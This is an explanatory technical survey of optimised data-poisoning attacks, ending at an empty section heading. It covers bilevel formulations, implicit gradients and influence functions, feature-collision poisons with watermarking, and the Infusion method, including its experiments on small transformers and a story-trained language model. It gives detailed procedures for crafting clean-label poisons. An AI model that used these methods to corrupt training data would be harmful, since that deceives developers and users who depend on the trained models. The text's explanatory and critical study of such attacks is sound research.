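# Optimised data poisoning: attacks that craft a few strong training examples

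## What a poisoning attack is and how its success is measured

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters examples in a training set, and somebody else trains a model on it. The added or altered examples are called poisons. If the attack works, they make the trained model do something the attacker wanted.

Training sets are vulnerable to poisoning because they are large and come mostly from strangers. Developers scrape text and images from the web, collect what users upload, and hire outside contractors to supply examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and most later work has been on image classifiers.

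Optimised poisoning is for an attacker who controls very little of the training data. The attacker uses calculation to adjust the content of each poison (for an image, its pixel values) until training on the poisons has the desired effect on a model that the attacker can inspect. An attacker who controls a large part of the data can achieve a lot with cruder methods, such as mislabelling thousands of examples.

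### The parties and their goals

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) illustrates the threat with a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants the system to pass one particular suitcase as safe and can modify a small part of the training set, so they slightly alter some images of harmless bags. A human checker inspects the whole training set, notices nothing wrong and labels the altered images correctly. The operator trains the classifier, sees normal accuracy on validation data and deploys it. The classifier works normally until it is shown the attacker's suitcase, which it classifies as safe.

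The operator and the operator's model are both called the victim. The image of the suitcase is the target, and "safe" is the adversarial label. The attacker has to compute the poisons before the operator's model exists, so they train or download their own classifier, called the surrogate model, and use that instead.

A targeted attack makes the model get one chosen input wrong while leaving the rest alone. A backdoor attack instead teaches the model to react to a trigger, such as a small sticker, so any suitcase with the sticker passes. Geiping and colleagues note that a backdoor attacker must be able to alter the input at test time as well as the training data, but need not know in advance which inputs they will want misclassified. An accuracy-degrading attack aims to make the model worse across the board. NIST calls this availability poisoning, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and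 colleagues, 2022) calls it indiscriminate, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) calls it untargeted. This kind of attack is the easiest to notice, because a victim who measures accuracy before deployment will see the drop, whereas a targeted attack barely changes accuracy.

### The bilevel problem

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until a quantity called the loss is small. The loss is high when the network's answer disagrees with the label and low when it agrees. Write $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ when the label is $y$. The training set has $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and the attacker may alter the first $P$ of them by adding a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to each. With a single target $x^t$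 and adversarial label $y^{\text{adv}}$, Geiping and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \ell\big(x^t,\,y^{\text{adv}};\,\theta_\Delta\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta_\Delta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta\big).$$

The set $\mathcal{C}$ holds the rules: no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, and $\Delta_i=0$ for every image beyond the first $P$.

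The right-hand part of the formula describes ordinary training, in which the victim finds weights that fit the whole training set, including the poisons. The left-hand part describes the attacker's goal, which is for the network with those weights to have low loss on the suitcase when the label is "safe". The attacker controls only $\Delta$, and must choose perturbations within the bound so that a victim who minimises the training loss as usual ends up with a model that gives the target the adversarial label. The problem is called bilevel because one minimisation is nested inside another.

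Other goals change only the left-hand side. For a backdoor, it is the loss on inputs that carry the trigger. For an attack that degrades accuracy, it is the error on ordinary test data, which the attacker maximises. Sosnin and colleagues express all of these goals as maximising a function $J(\theta)$ of the trained weights.

This problem is hard to solve. Evaluating one candidate set of poisons exactly takes a full training run, and improving the set requires knowing how each pixel affected the result. Sosnin and colleagues find exact optima by encoding the data changes, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem for a solver, but only for small linear models with the initial weights and data order fixed beforehand. For deep networks, all attacks use approximations. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats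 methods that avoid the bilevel problem as heuristics for solving it.

The attacker might not want an exact solution anyway. The victim's training run starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and the attacker doesn't know either. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found that poisons computed on one surrogate network overfit to that network's weights and failed to steer newly initialised networks. The attacker therefore does better with poisons that work tolerably across many training runs than with poisons perfected for a single run.

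### Why the attacker needs optimisation at all

An attacker who controlled the labels and did not have to follow the rules in $\mathcal{C}$ would have little to compute, because they could add the suitcase image itself to the training set with the label "safe". A deep network can fit almost any training data, so when the victim minimises the training loss, they also minimise the attacker's loss. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) calls this the "one-shot attack". NIST also describes wrong labels as an effective targeted attack for anyone who controls the labelling.

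*Truth Serum* (2022), a privacy study about inferring whether a given image was in a training set, uses this baseline as its method and gives an idea of how few copies it takes. It reports inserting between 1 and 16 mislabelled copies of an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, into training sets of 25,000 images. For one picture of a ship, models trained with no poisons and without the correctly labelled original gave the true label at least 99.98% confidence. With 16 mislabelled copies, about 0.06% of the training set, that confidence fell to 2.4% or less, and it stayed below 29% even when the correctly labelled original was also in the training data. These figures are for a single image, from models carrying poisons for many other images at the same time, and they measure lost confidence in the right answer rather than attack success. Still, the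 baseline is strong enough that an optimised attack has to work where mislabelled copies are not available to be worth using.

Attackers often have no control over labels. Someone who posts pictures on the web for a scraper to collect, for example, does not choose how a reviewer will later label them, and in malware detection the labels typically come from third-party antivirus software. The poison must therefore meet the clean-label condition, which means it must still look, to whoever labels it, like a member of the class it is supposed to belong to. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter labels, inputs or both, and clean-label attacks alter only inputs.

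The perturbation bound limits how much each pixel can change, as a proxy for what a human would notice. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of $\varepsilon=8$ lets each one move by about 3% of that range. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) re-ran several attacks published as clean-label and found visibly distorted poisons, including a cat that nobody would recognise as one. A success rate means very little without its perturbation bound, because a tighter bound can sharply reduce it. Under $\varepsilon=8$, the success rate of the attack of Shafahi and colleagues fell from 92% to 7%. Another attack, which had used a bound of 25.5, fell only from 88% to 80%.

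The poison budget is the amount of training data the attacker controls. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. Someone who runs one website therefore controls only a small share of one class, and in a problem with 1,000 classes, even 10% of one class is only 0.01% of the data. At such small shares, an ordinary, correctly labelled picture of a harmless bag doesn't help the attacker. Optimisation lets the attacker make a few pictures that look ordinary but have an effect that ordinary pictures don't.

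### What the victim trains and what the attacker knows

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on which weights the victim's training can change. Many developers download a trained network, freeze its feature extractor (the layers that turn an image into a vector of numbers), and train only the last layer, which sorts those vectors into classes. Others start from the downloaded weights but train every layer, which is called full fine-tuning. Training from scratch starts with random weights in every layer.

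Shafahi and colleagues tested the first two settings. When only the last layer was trained, to tell dogs from fish, one poison per target succeeded for all 1,099 targets they tried. They point out that this task was unusually favourable to the attack because the last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. When all layers were trained, about 50 poisons achieved success rates of up to 60%. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, where the model is trained from scratch, the same attack succeeded in about 1% of trials. Papers often call the first two settings "transfer learning", a term unrelated to whether poisons transfer from one model to another.

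The attacker's knowledge varies too. At one extreme, the attacker has the victim's exact model. This is plausible when the victim uses a frozen extractor, because many developers use the same few public networks. When the victim trains from scratch, the exact model does not exist yet when the attacker makes the poisons, so the attacker can normally know at most the architecture, the arrangement of layers. Geiping and colleagues assume this much and call it a grey-box setting. An attacker who knows neither the weights nor the architecture has to make poisons on one kind of network and rely on them working on another.

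Papers do not use the usual labels for these levels, white-, grey- and black-box, consistently. NIST defines a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge of the system. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) counts an attack as black-box when the surrogate differs from the victim in any one of three respects (architecture, training configuration or training data), so an attack whose surrogate differs only in learning rate would qualify. It is therefore safer to check exactly how the surrogate differed from the victim than to rely on the label.

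The formula uses the exact target image, $x^t$, so the attacker must know it in advance. But a suitcase on a conveyor belt will not look exactly as it did in the attacker's photograph. As a rough test of how much such differences matter, Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image left to right after computing the poisons. The success of Shafahi and colleagues' attack dropped from 92% to 7%, and that of the second attack from 88% to 40%. Some real changes would be smaller than mirroring and others larger, but the luggage attack looks harder to carry out than it first appears.

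### Counting successes and counting poisons

Huang and colleagues define the success rate of a targeted attack as the fraction of attempts in which the victim model gives the target the adversarial label. Any other wrong label counts as a failure. For a backdoor attack, the success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. It should be reported with the model's accuracy on clean inputs, because a backdoor that ruins the model will not stay hidden. Accuracy-degrading attacks are measured by how far test accuracy falls, rather than by a success rate.

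Each attempt against a victim trained from scratch requires a full training run, so samples are small. Geiping and colleagues typically used 10 targets and trained 8 victims on the poisons for each. The resulting 80 models are not 80 independent trials, because a target that is hard to attack in one victim tends to be hard in the others. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most tests and gave the standard error $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $n$ the number of trials. At a success rate of 50%, this is 5 percentage points for 100 trials and almost 16 for ten. At least one of the attacks they re-tested had originally been tested in only ten randomised trials on CIFAR-10.

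An average success rate can also hide a split between easy and hard targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports 900 attacks by gradient matching, the method of *Witches' Brew*, on 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, each paired with all nine wrong labels. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. A researcher who picks targets by hand can therefore unintentionally get a success rate almost anywhere in that range.

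The budget should be stated as both a count $P$ and a share $\rho=P/N$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), so a budget of 1% is 500 poisons. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has 1,281,167 training images, so a budget of 0.1% is about 1,280 poisons. The ImageNet share is ten times smaller, but the attacker has to make more than twice as many images.

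Holding the poisoned share fixed does not make experiments comparable either. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% while raising the number of poisons from 5 to 500 and the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of one attack on fine-tuned models fell from 100% to 26%, while that of a backdoor attack on models trained from scratch rose from 6% to 92%. These attacks ran in different set-ups, but results were also inconsistent in a common one, where the first attack's success rate rose from 19% with 5 poisons to 33% with 25, then dropped to 4% with 500. For language models, the number of poisons may be more informative than the share, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number needed hardly grows with the training set.

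## Computing how one training example moves the model

An attacker could measure how each pixel of a poison affects the trained model by altering one pixel at a time and retraining the surrogate, but even a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels would require 784 extra training runs before the first optimisation step. For some models, if training has settled at a minimum of the loss, the attacker can instead use calculus to compute the effect of every pixel at once from one trained model.

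### Support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used this shortcut against a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and tries to keep a margin on either side. In their accuracy-degrading attack, the attacker adds a mislabelled example $x_c$ to the training set and adjusts it to maximise the classifier's loss on a separate validation set. They assumed the attacker knows the training data, which they admit is usually unrealistic, though an attacker could use similar data instead.

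A support vector machine classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$f(x)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,y_j\,K(x_j,x)+b.$$

Here $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs (in the linear case it is their dot product), and each label $y_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Training chooses the constant $b$ and, for every training point, a weight $\alpha_j$ between 0 and a cap $C$. Points beyond the margin on the correct side get weight 0 and have no effect on the boundary. Points inside the margin or on the wrong side get weight $C$. Points exactly on the edge of the margin satisfy $y_i f(x_i)=1$ and get a weight in between.

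These equalities make the attack computable. If the attacker moves $x_c$ a tiny distance, the retrained classifier must satisfy them again, together with the condition $\sum_j\alpha_j y_j=0$. So $b$ and the weights of the edge points must shift by just enough to cancel the disturbance. Writing $s$ for the edge points and $Q_{ij}=y_iy_jK(x_i,x_j)$, the shift is the solution of the linear equations

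$$Q_{ss}\,d\alpha_s+y_s\,db=-\alpha_c\,dQ_{sc},\qquad y_s^\top d\alpha_s=0.$$

The chain rule then turns this into a change in validation loss.

The formula is exact as long as no training point moves from one group to another, so Biggio and colleagues use small, fixed steps. They copy an example of the class under attack, flip its label, and then repeatedly retrain, compute the gradient and move the poison until the loss stops rising. The attack can stall if the poison reaches a place where its weight is $\alpha_c=0$, because the formula then gives no direction. In the linear case, the error can keep growing as the poison moves away from the real data, so the attacker has to confine the poison to a box.

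They tested the attack on pairs of digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one poison raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack starts from a randomly chosen mislabelled image, and the lower figures already include the harm that image does, so the rise is due to the optimisation. But the results varied a lot between repeated runs, and one poison was about 1% of this small training set. The poisons were also not clean-label. One was a 7 labelled as a 1, and the attack had straightened the lower stroke of the 7.

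### The implicit gradient

The same reasoning works for any model whose training ends at a smooth minimum. Let $x_p$ be the poison, with label $y_p$, and let $\theta$ be the trained weights. At the minimum, the gradient of the total training loss is zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)=0.$$

Moving the poison by a small amount $dx_p$ disturbs this balance. Retraining restores it by moving the weights by some $d\theta$, so to first order the two changes must cancel:

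$$H\,d\theta+M\,dx_p=0,\qquad H=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta^2\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),\qquad M=\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_p,y_p;\theta).$$

Solving for the change in the weights gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dx_p}=-H^{-1}M.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how firmly the whole training set holds the weights in place in each direction. $M$, the mixed derivative, measures how the poison's own pull on the weights changes as its pixels change. For a targeted attack, one more application of the chain rule gives the effect on the attacker's loss:

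$$\frac{d}{dx_p}\,\ell(x^t,y^{\text{adv}};\theta)=-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x^t,y^{\text{adv}};\theta)^\top H^{-1}M.$$

This gradient has one number per pixel, and the attacker changes each pixel in whichever direction lowers the loss. The name "implicit gradient" comes from the implicit function theorem, which justifies differentiating $\theta$ without a formula for it.

The theorem applies only if the weights are at a minimum, the Hessian is invertible, and the equations that define the minimum are differentiable. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) acknowledges that these conditions look restrictive but lists perceptrons, logistic regression and linear support vector machines among the classifiers that researchers have attacked this way. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) writes the gradient out in full for logistic regression.

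### A worked example

Suppose the victim fits a line through the origin, $y=wx$, by minimising half the squared error. The clean points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ give a slope of exactly 1. The attacker adds a point $(x,-1)$, may choose any $x$ between $-2$ and $2$, and wants the slope to be as low as possible. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$:

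$$w(x)=\frac{5-x}{5+x^2}.$$

A poison at $x=1$ lowers the slope to 0.667. At $x=2$ the slope is 0.333, the lowest the attacker can reach.

Because this model has a formula for its trained weight, the implicit gradient is easy to check. Differentiating the formula directly gives

$$\frac{dw}{dx}=\frac{x^2-10x-5}{(5+x^2)^2},$$

which at $x=1$ is $-14/36$, or $-0.389$. For the implicit version, the Hessian is the sum of the squared inputs, $1+4+1=6$. The gradient of the poison's loss with respect to $w$ is $x(wx+1)$, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $2wx+1$. At $x=1$ and $w=2/3$ this is $7/3$. The implicit gradient is therefore $-\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac73=-0.389$, the same number.

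The gradient is accurate only near the current point. Extrapolating from $x=1$ to $x=2$ in one step predicts a slope of 0.278, but the actual slope is 0.333, which is why attacks of this kind take small steps and retrain between them. The result also depends on the starting point. At $x=-1$ the derivative is $+0.167$, so an attacker who starts there moves left, ends at $x=-2$ with a slope of 0.778, and never finds the much better poison at $x=2$. Without the bound, a poison at $x=-10$ would give a slope of 0.143, and the best choice, near $x=10.5$, would make the slope slightly negative.

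Now copy the clean data $m$ times. With $k$ poisons at $x=2$, the slope is

$$\frac{5m-2k}{5m+4k},$$

and it equals 0.333 only when $k=m$.

| Clean points ($2m$) | Slope with one poison at $x=2$ | Poisons needed for a slope of 0.333 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.889 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.988 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

The attacker always needs a third of the training set, because every clean point adds to the Hessian and makes the slope harder to move.

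Models with many weights can be much easier to poison than this, because the clean data may constrain some weights tightly and others hardly at all. Suppose each input has a second feature, with its own weight, that is zero in all the clean data. A single poisoned example with input $(0,1)$ and label $-1$ sets the second weight to $-1$, however large $m$ is. A backdoor trigger that never occurs in clean data is somewhat like this second feature.

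### Influence functions

Statisticians arrived at nearly the same formula by asking how a fitted model would change if one observation counted for slightly more. They call the answer an influence function. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to neural networks, mainly to find the training examples responsible for a given prediction. If example $i$ gets a small extra weight $\eta$ in the training loss, the trained weights change at the rate

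$$\frac{d\theta}{d\eta}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

Setting $\eta=-1$ estimates the effect of deleting the example. Adding an altered copy and deleting the original estimates the effect of altering it. For a small alteration, the difference between the two copies' gradients is $M$ times the alteration, which gives the implicit gradient again. Koh and Liang therefore describe their attack as mathematically equivalent to Biggio and colleagues' attack. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) compares the two derivations and notes that both need the inverse Hessian.

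That inverse is the practical obstacle. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang never build it. They need only the product of $H^{-1}$ with one vector $v$, the gradient of the target's loss, and they can approximate this with the series

$$H^{-1}v=v+(I-H)v+(I-H)^2v+\dots$$

after scaling the loss so that the series converges. Each term requires multiplying a vector by the Hessian, which costs about as much as an ordinary gradient, and they use a randomly sampled training example at each step in place of the full training set. The result does not depend on which training image the attacker might alter, so one calculation per target serves for all of them.

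### One altered image against 591 targets

Koh and Liang tested the attack on a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. They took Inception v3, a public image network, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer on 900 images of each class. The classifier labelled 591 of 600 test images correctly, and they targeted each of the 591 separately. For each target, they altered training images in the direction given by the influence formula, retrained the last layer, and repeated these two steps up to 100 times.

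Altering one training image out of 1,800 flipped the prediction on 335 of the targets, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten, about 0.6% of the training set, flipped all but one.

Koh and Liang allowed only changes to the training images that vanish when each pixel is rounded to a whole number from 0 to 255. Nobody could see such changes, but an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store them either, so a real attacker would have to deliver training data at higher precision or make larger changes. The attack worked because the frozen network amplified the changes. An altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class in pixel space, but by about as much as that average distance in feature space.

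Koh and Liang also found that the attack pushed training images in directions where the other images varied little, as with the second feature in the slope example. They expected attacks to become harder as training sets grow. Ambiguous images worked best as poisons because the model has a high loss on them, so they have a larger effect on the weights. An invisible change to one photograph of a dog and a fish flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 pictures of the first author's dog.

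This setting was easy for the attacker, who had the frozen network and the training set and needed to move only the last layer. Shafahi and colleagues' warning about their own, very similar dog-and-fish classifier applies here too. Training only the last layer also amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, which has the single smooth minimum that the theory assumes.

### How well the formula fits neural networks

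The formula's assumptions no longer hold when the victim trains every layer. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the loss of a neural network often curves downwards or is flat in some directions, and that developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, but this changes what the formula estimates.

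Koh and Liang tested their method on a small network that had not converged. They predicted how deleting each of 100 influential examples would change the loss on a test image, then deleted the examples one at a time and retrained. The predicted and actual changes had an encouraging correlation of 0.86, but the network had only 2,616 weights, and each retraining run continued from the trained weights instead of starting afresh.

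*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), summarising earlier work, reports that influence functions poorly predict the results of full retraining without a given example. They come closer to describing a model that starts at the trained weights and gets worse at that example while staying near where it started. According to the survey of earlier tests in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), random initial weights and other randomness in training account for much of the mismatch with full retraining.

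The formula's estimates can be wrong even for simple models. In the slope example, the fitted slope is 0.333 with the poison at $x=2$ included. The gradient of the poison's loss is $10/3$ and the Hessian is 9, so the formula predicts that deleting the poison will raise the slope by 0.370. The slope actually rises by 0.667. The estimate is too low because the Hessian still includes the deleted point. Replacing 9 with 5, the Hessian for the clean data alone, gives the right answer. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that underestimates are common when a model has about as many weights as training examples or more, even for logistic regression.

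An attacker can tolerate some error in these estimates. They need a direction that improves the poison, and they can correct for an inaccurate step size if they retrain after each step. The evidence is mixed on whether influence functions can also help them choose which examples to alter. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences. The examples with high scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. Exact metagradients, which differentiate through every training step, do not assume that training has reached a minimum.

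### Infusion: influence functions at a larger scale

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) applied the idea to networks in which every layer is trained. The attacker alters existing training examples and adds none. The main experiment used a ResNet, a standard type of image network, trained on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10.

The attacker first trains the network for nine epochs (passes through the training data) and chooses a target image and an adversarial label. They then need the inverse Hessian, which Rosser and colleagues approximate with a method called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and represents the layer's part of the Hessian as a product of two much smaller matrices, with a correction to their scale. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the exact part would have about 69 billion entries, while each of the two smaller matrices has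 262,144.

The attacker uses this approximation to score the training images by their influence on the goal, then selects the 100 images (0.2% of the training set) that work most strongly against that goal. Rosser and colleagues compared this rule with four others, including choosing images at random and choosing those that already helped most, and it produced the strongest attacks. The attacker then alters the 100 images by projected gradient ascent. Each step moves the pixels in the direction that the formula predicts will favour the adversarial label, and cuts back any change that exceeds the perturbation bound. After 50 steps, the altered images replace the originals and the network trains for a tenth epoch.

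The probability of the adversarial label rose in all 2,000 trials, by an average of 23.2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 27.6. The label was the top prediction in 10% of trials before the attack and 37.35% after it. Huang and colleagues would exclude the 200 trials in which the network already predicted that label. The attack changed the prediction to the adversarial label in 547 of the remaining 1,800, a success rate of about 30%. Random noise in place of the computed changes had almost no effect.

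It is hard to tell how visible the changes were, because Rosser and colleagues give a bound of 1.0 and a step size of 0.001 but not the scale of the pixel values. If no step moves a pixel by more than the step size, 50 steps move it by at most 0.05, well below the bound. A change of 0.05 would be about 13 of the 255 levels on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer if the pixel values had been standardised first, as is common. The stated bound is therefore little help in predicting how the attack would perform under a limit such as $\varepsilon=8$.

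Infusion usually worked less well than inserting 100 copies of the target image with the adversarial label, so it is useful mainly to an attacker who cannot control labels. The main result also covers only one epoch of training on the altered data. The effect generally shrank as Rosser and colleagues started the poisoned training earlier, approaching full training from scratch, as one would expect if influence functions describe small departures from an already trained model. Transfer between networks was weak, and Rosser and colleagues call it inconsistent. Images altered using the ResNet affected a simpler convolutional network on some targets, and vice versa.

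### Infusion on language models

The effects on text were much smaller. Rosser and colleagues first trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Caesar ciphers, which shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The attack was meant to make the model apply the wrong shift. It made that shift more probable, but the model usually stayed confident in the right one. With a 26-letter alphabet, the attack worked better when the difference between the two shifts shared a factor with 26. With 29 letters, a prime number, it was weaker throughout. Rosser and colleagues take this to mean that the attack mostly amplifies patterns the model has already learned, since transformers trained on such arithmetic tend to represent numbers as positions on a circle.

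They also attacked a language model with 8 million weights that they had trained on 2.12 million short children's stories. They wanted it to predict one animal word where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" in place of "bee". Words are not continuous like pixels, so the attack replaced each token (a word or part of a word) with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, adjusted the probabilities by gradient steps, and then took the most likely token at each position. This changed about 19 tokens, roughly a tenth of the text, in each of 100 stories. They then repeated the model's last 1,000 training steps with those 100 stories among the 64,000 used.

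Across the 90 pairs of different animals, the chosen word gained more probability than the other animal words, so the effect was specific. But it became more likely than the original word at only about 0.1% of positions. The edits were also easy to spot. One story in the bee-to-cat attack began "Once upon a stern there one". The attack had also replaced "cat" with "bee" in the story, which a person with that goal would not think to do. Rewriting influential examples with a language model can keep such poisons readable.

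Rosser and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive full pretraining or the training that follows it. The image and story experiments differed in several ways, including the amount of data and whether it consisted of pixels or tokens, so the results don't show which difference weakened the attack.

### Linear classifiers can be poisoned more cheaply

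The implicit gradient may not be worth computing for simple models, even though it is most reliable there. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* that an attacker can degrade a linear classifier without solving the bilevel problem. Biggio had led the original attack on support vector machines.

In this method, the attacker places poisons where examples of one class are densest and gives them the label of another class, so that no straight boundary can separate the two. The attacker mixes a few random examples of the first class and adjusts the proportions to maximise an estimate of that class's density at the mixture. For MNIST, it was enough to optimise 15 proportions instead of 784 pixel values. The attacker does not need the victim's training set and never retrains a model.

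On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the density method reduced accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks did, and sometimes more when the victim's regularisation (its penalty on large weights) was weak. It was also much faster, taking 9 seconds to make 75 poisons against a logistic regression that separated frogs from ships, while the bilevel attack took 16,851 seconds (about 4.7 hours). Against a support vector machine that separated the digits 4 and 0, the density method made 100 poisons in 11 seconds and the bilevel attack took 123 seconds.

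The objection is a good one when the attacker wants to lower a linear model's accuracy and can choose wrong labels and add plenty of data. The timings are for poisons that made up 20% of the training set, and Cinà and colleagues left non-linear classifiers to future work. Their results do not show that a density rule could flip one chosen prediction with one or two correctly labelled images, as Koh and Liang's attack did. Researchers also still use the bilevel approach for linear models. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) starts from the bilevel problem and turns it into a single-level one by replacing the victim's training with the equations that hold at the minimum of the training loss.

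Cinà and colleagues point out that there were already ways to carry out targeted attacks on neural networks with little computation, without solving the bilevel problem. One is to move a poisoned training example close to the target in the network's feature space.

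## Moving poisons close to the target in feature space

The last layer of a neural network works only on the feature extractor's output, so two images with nearly identical feature vectors get nearly identical scores, however different they look to a person. Shafahi and colleagues' Poison Frogs attack exploits this. The attacker takes an image of the adversarial class, such as a frog, and changes its pixels slightly until the extractor maps it next to the target, such as an airplane. Researchers call this a feature collision. A human checker still sees a frog and labels it "frog". If the victim's classifier fits that label, it has to assign the surrounding part of feature space to frogs, including the point where the airplane lies.

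### One poison against a frozen extractor

Write $\phi(x)$ for the vector that the extractor computes from image $x$, and $x_b$ for the unaltered image of the adversarial class, called the base image. The poison is

$$x_p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x^t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2.$$

The first term is the distance to the target in feature space. The second penalises visible change, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The formula does not include the victim's training procedure or the rest of the training data, so the attacker needs only the extractor, a base image and the target image. The attacker does not have to retrain a model or approximate a Hessian.

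The attacker starts from the base image and repeats two steps:

$$\hat x=x-\lambda\,\nabla_x\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^t)\|^2,\qquad x\leftarrow\frac{\hat x+\lambda\beta\,x_b}{1+\lambda\beta}.$$

The first step adjusts the pixel values in the direction that brings the image's features closer to the target's, with step size $\lambda$. The second averages the result with the base image, which partly restores its original appearance. Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the feature distance fell below 3, a threshold they based on the smallest distance between any two training images.

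This method produced the single poisons that succeeded against every target in the dog-and-fish task. The victim models gave the wrong label with a median confidence of 99.6%, while their accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The single poison turned the boundary between dogs and fish by an average of 23 degrees, mostly in the first epoch.

The success rate stayed at 100% when Shafahi and colleagues replaced the penalty with a perturbation bound of 2. Koh and Liang's lower rate with one altered image is not strictly comparable, because they set a tighter limit on pixel changes. Adding cats as a third class did not change the success rate in 100 further trials. The three-class test favoured the attacker as much as the two-class one, because the last layer had 6,144 weights to fit 2,701 images.

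### Retraining every layer, and the watermark

The attack is much harder when the victim retrains the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues tested it on a small CIFAR-10 network, starting from trained weights and training for ten more epochs with the poison in the data. They first used a single poison, an image of a frog whose features matched those of a target airplane. After retraining, the network still classified the airplane correctly. The boundary between the classes had hardly moved, but the early layers had changed, and the poison's features had moved back among those of the other frogs. The attack had relied on a flaw in the early layers that let a small change in pixels give a frog the features of an airplane, and training on the poison with the label "frog" corrected that flaw.

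To prevent this, the attacker can put some of the target's actual content into the poison. Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it:

$$x_b\leftarrow\gamma\,x^t+(1-\gamma)\,x_b.$$

They call this watermarking, and $\gamma$ is the opacity of the watermark. They also used many poisons, each made from a different base image, so that the network would have to find features that separate all of them from the target.

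At 30% opacity, 50 poisons (0.1% of the training set) passed birds off as dogs in about 60% of 30 trials, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Success rose as the number of poisons increased from 1 to 70, and fell when the opacity was reduced to 20%. In another test, 50 poisons passed off 53% of randomly chosen airplanes as frogs, and 70% of the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly with the least confidence. In the successful attacks, the boundary again stayed where it was, and retraining moved the target's features into the adversarial class along with those of the poisons.

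Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on one airplane image, removing one part of the attack at a time. It failed without the watermark, without the optimisation, and when all the poisons came from one base image. Huang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning experiment and also found that feature collision failed without the watermark.

The watermark makes it harder to call the poisons clean-label. At 30% opacity, blending can shift a pixel by up to 76 of the 255 levels, far more than a bound such as $\varepsilon=8$ allows. Shafahi and colleagues say people often fail to recognise the target at this opacity in such small images, although it is noticeable at 50%. Their poisoned dog images looked cleaner than their poisoned frog images.

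### Surrounding the target

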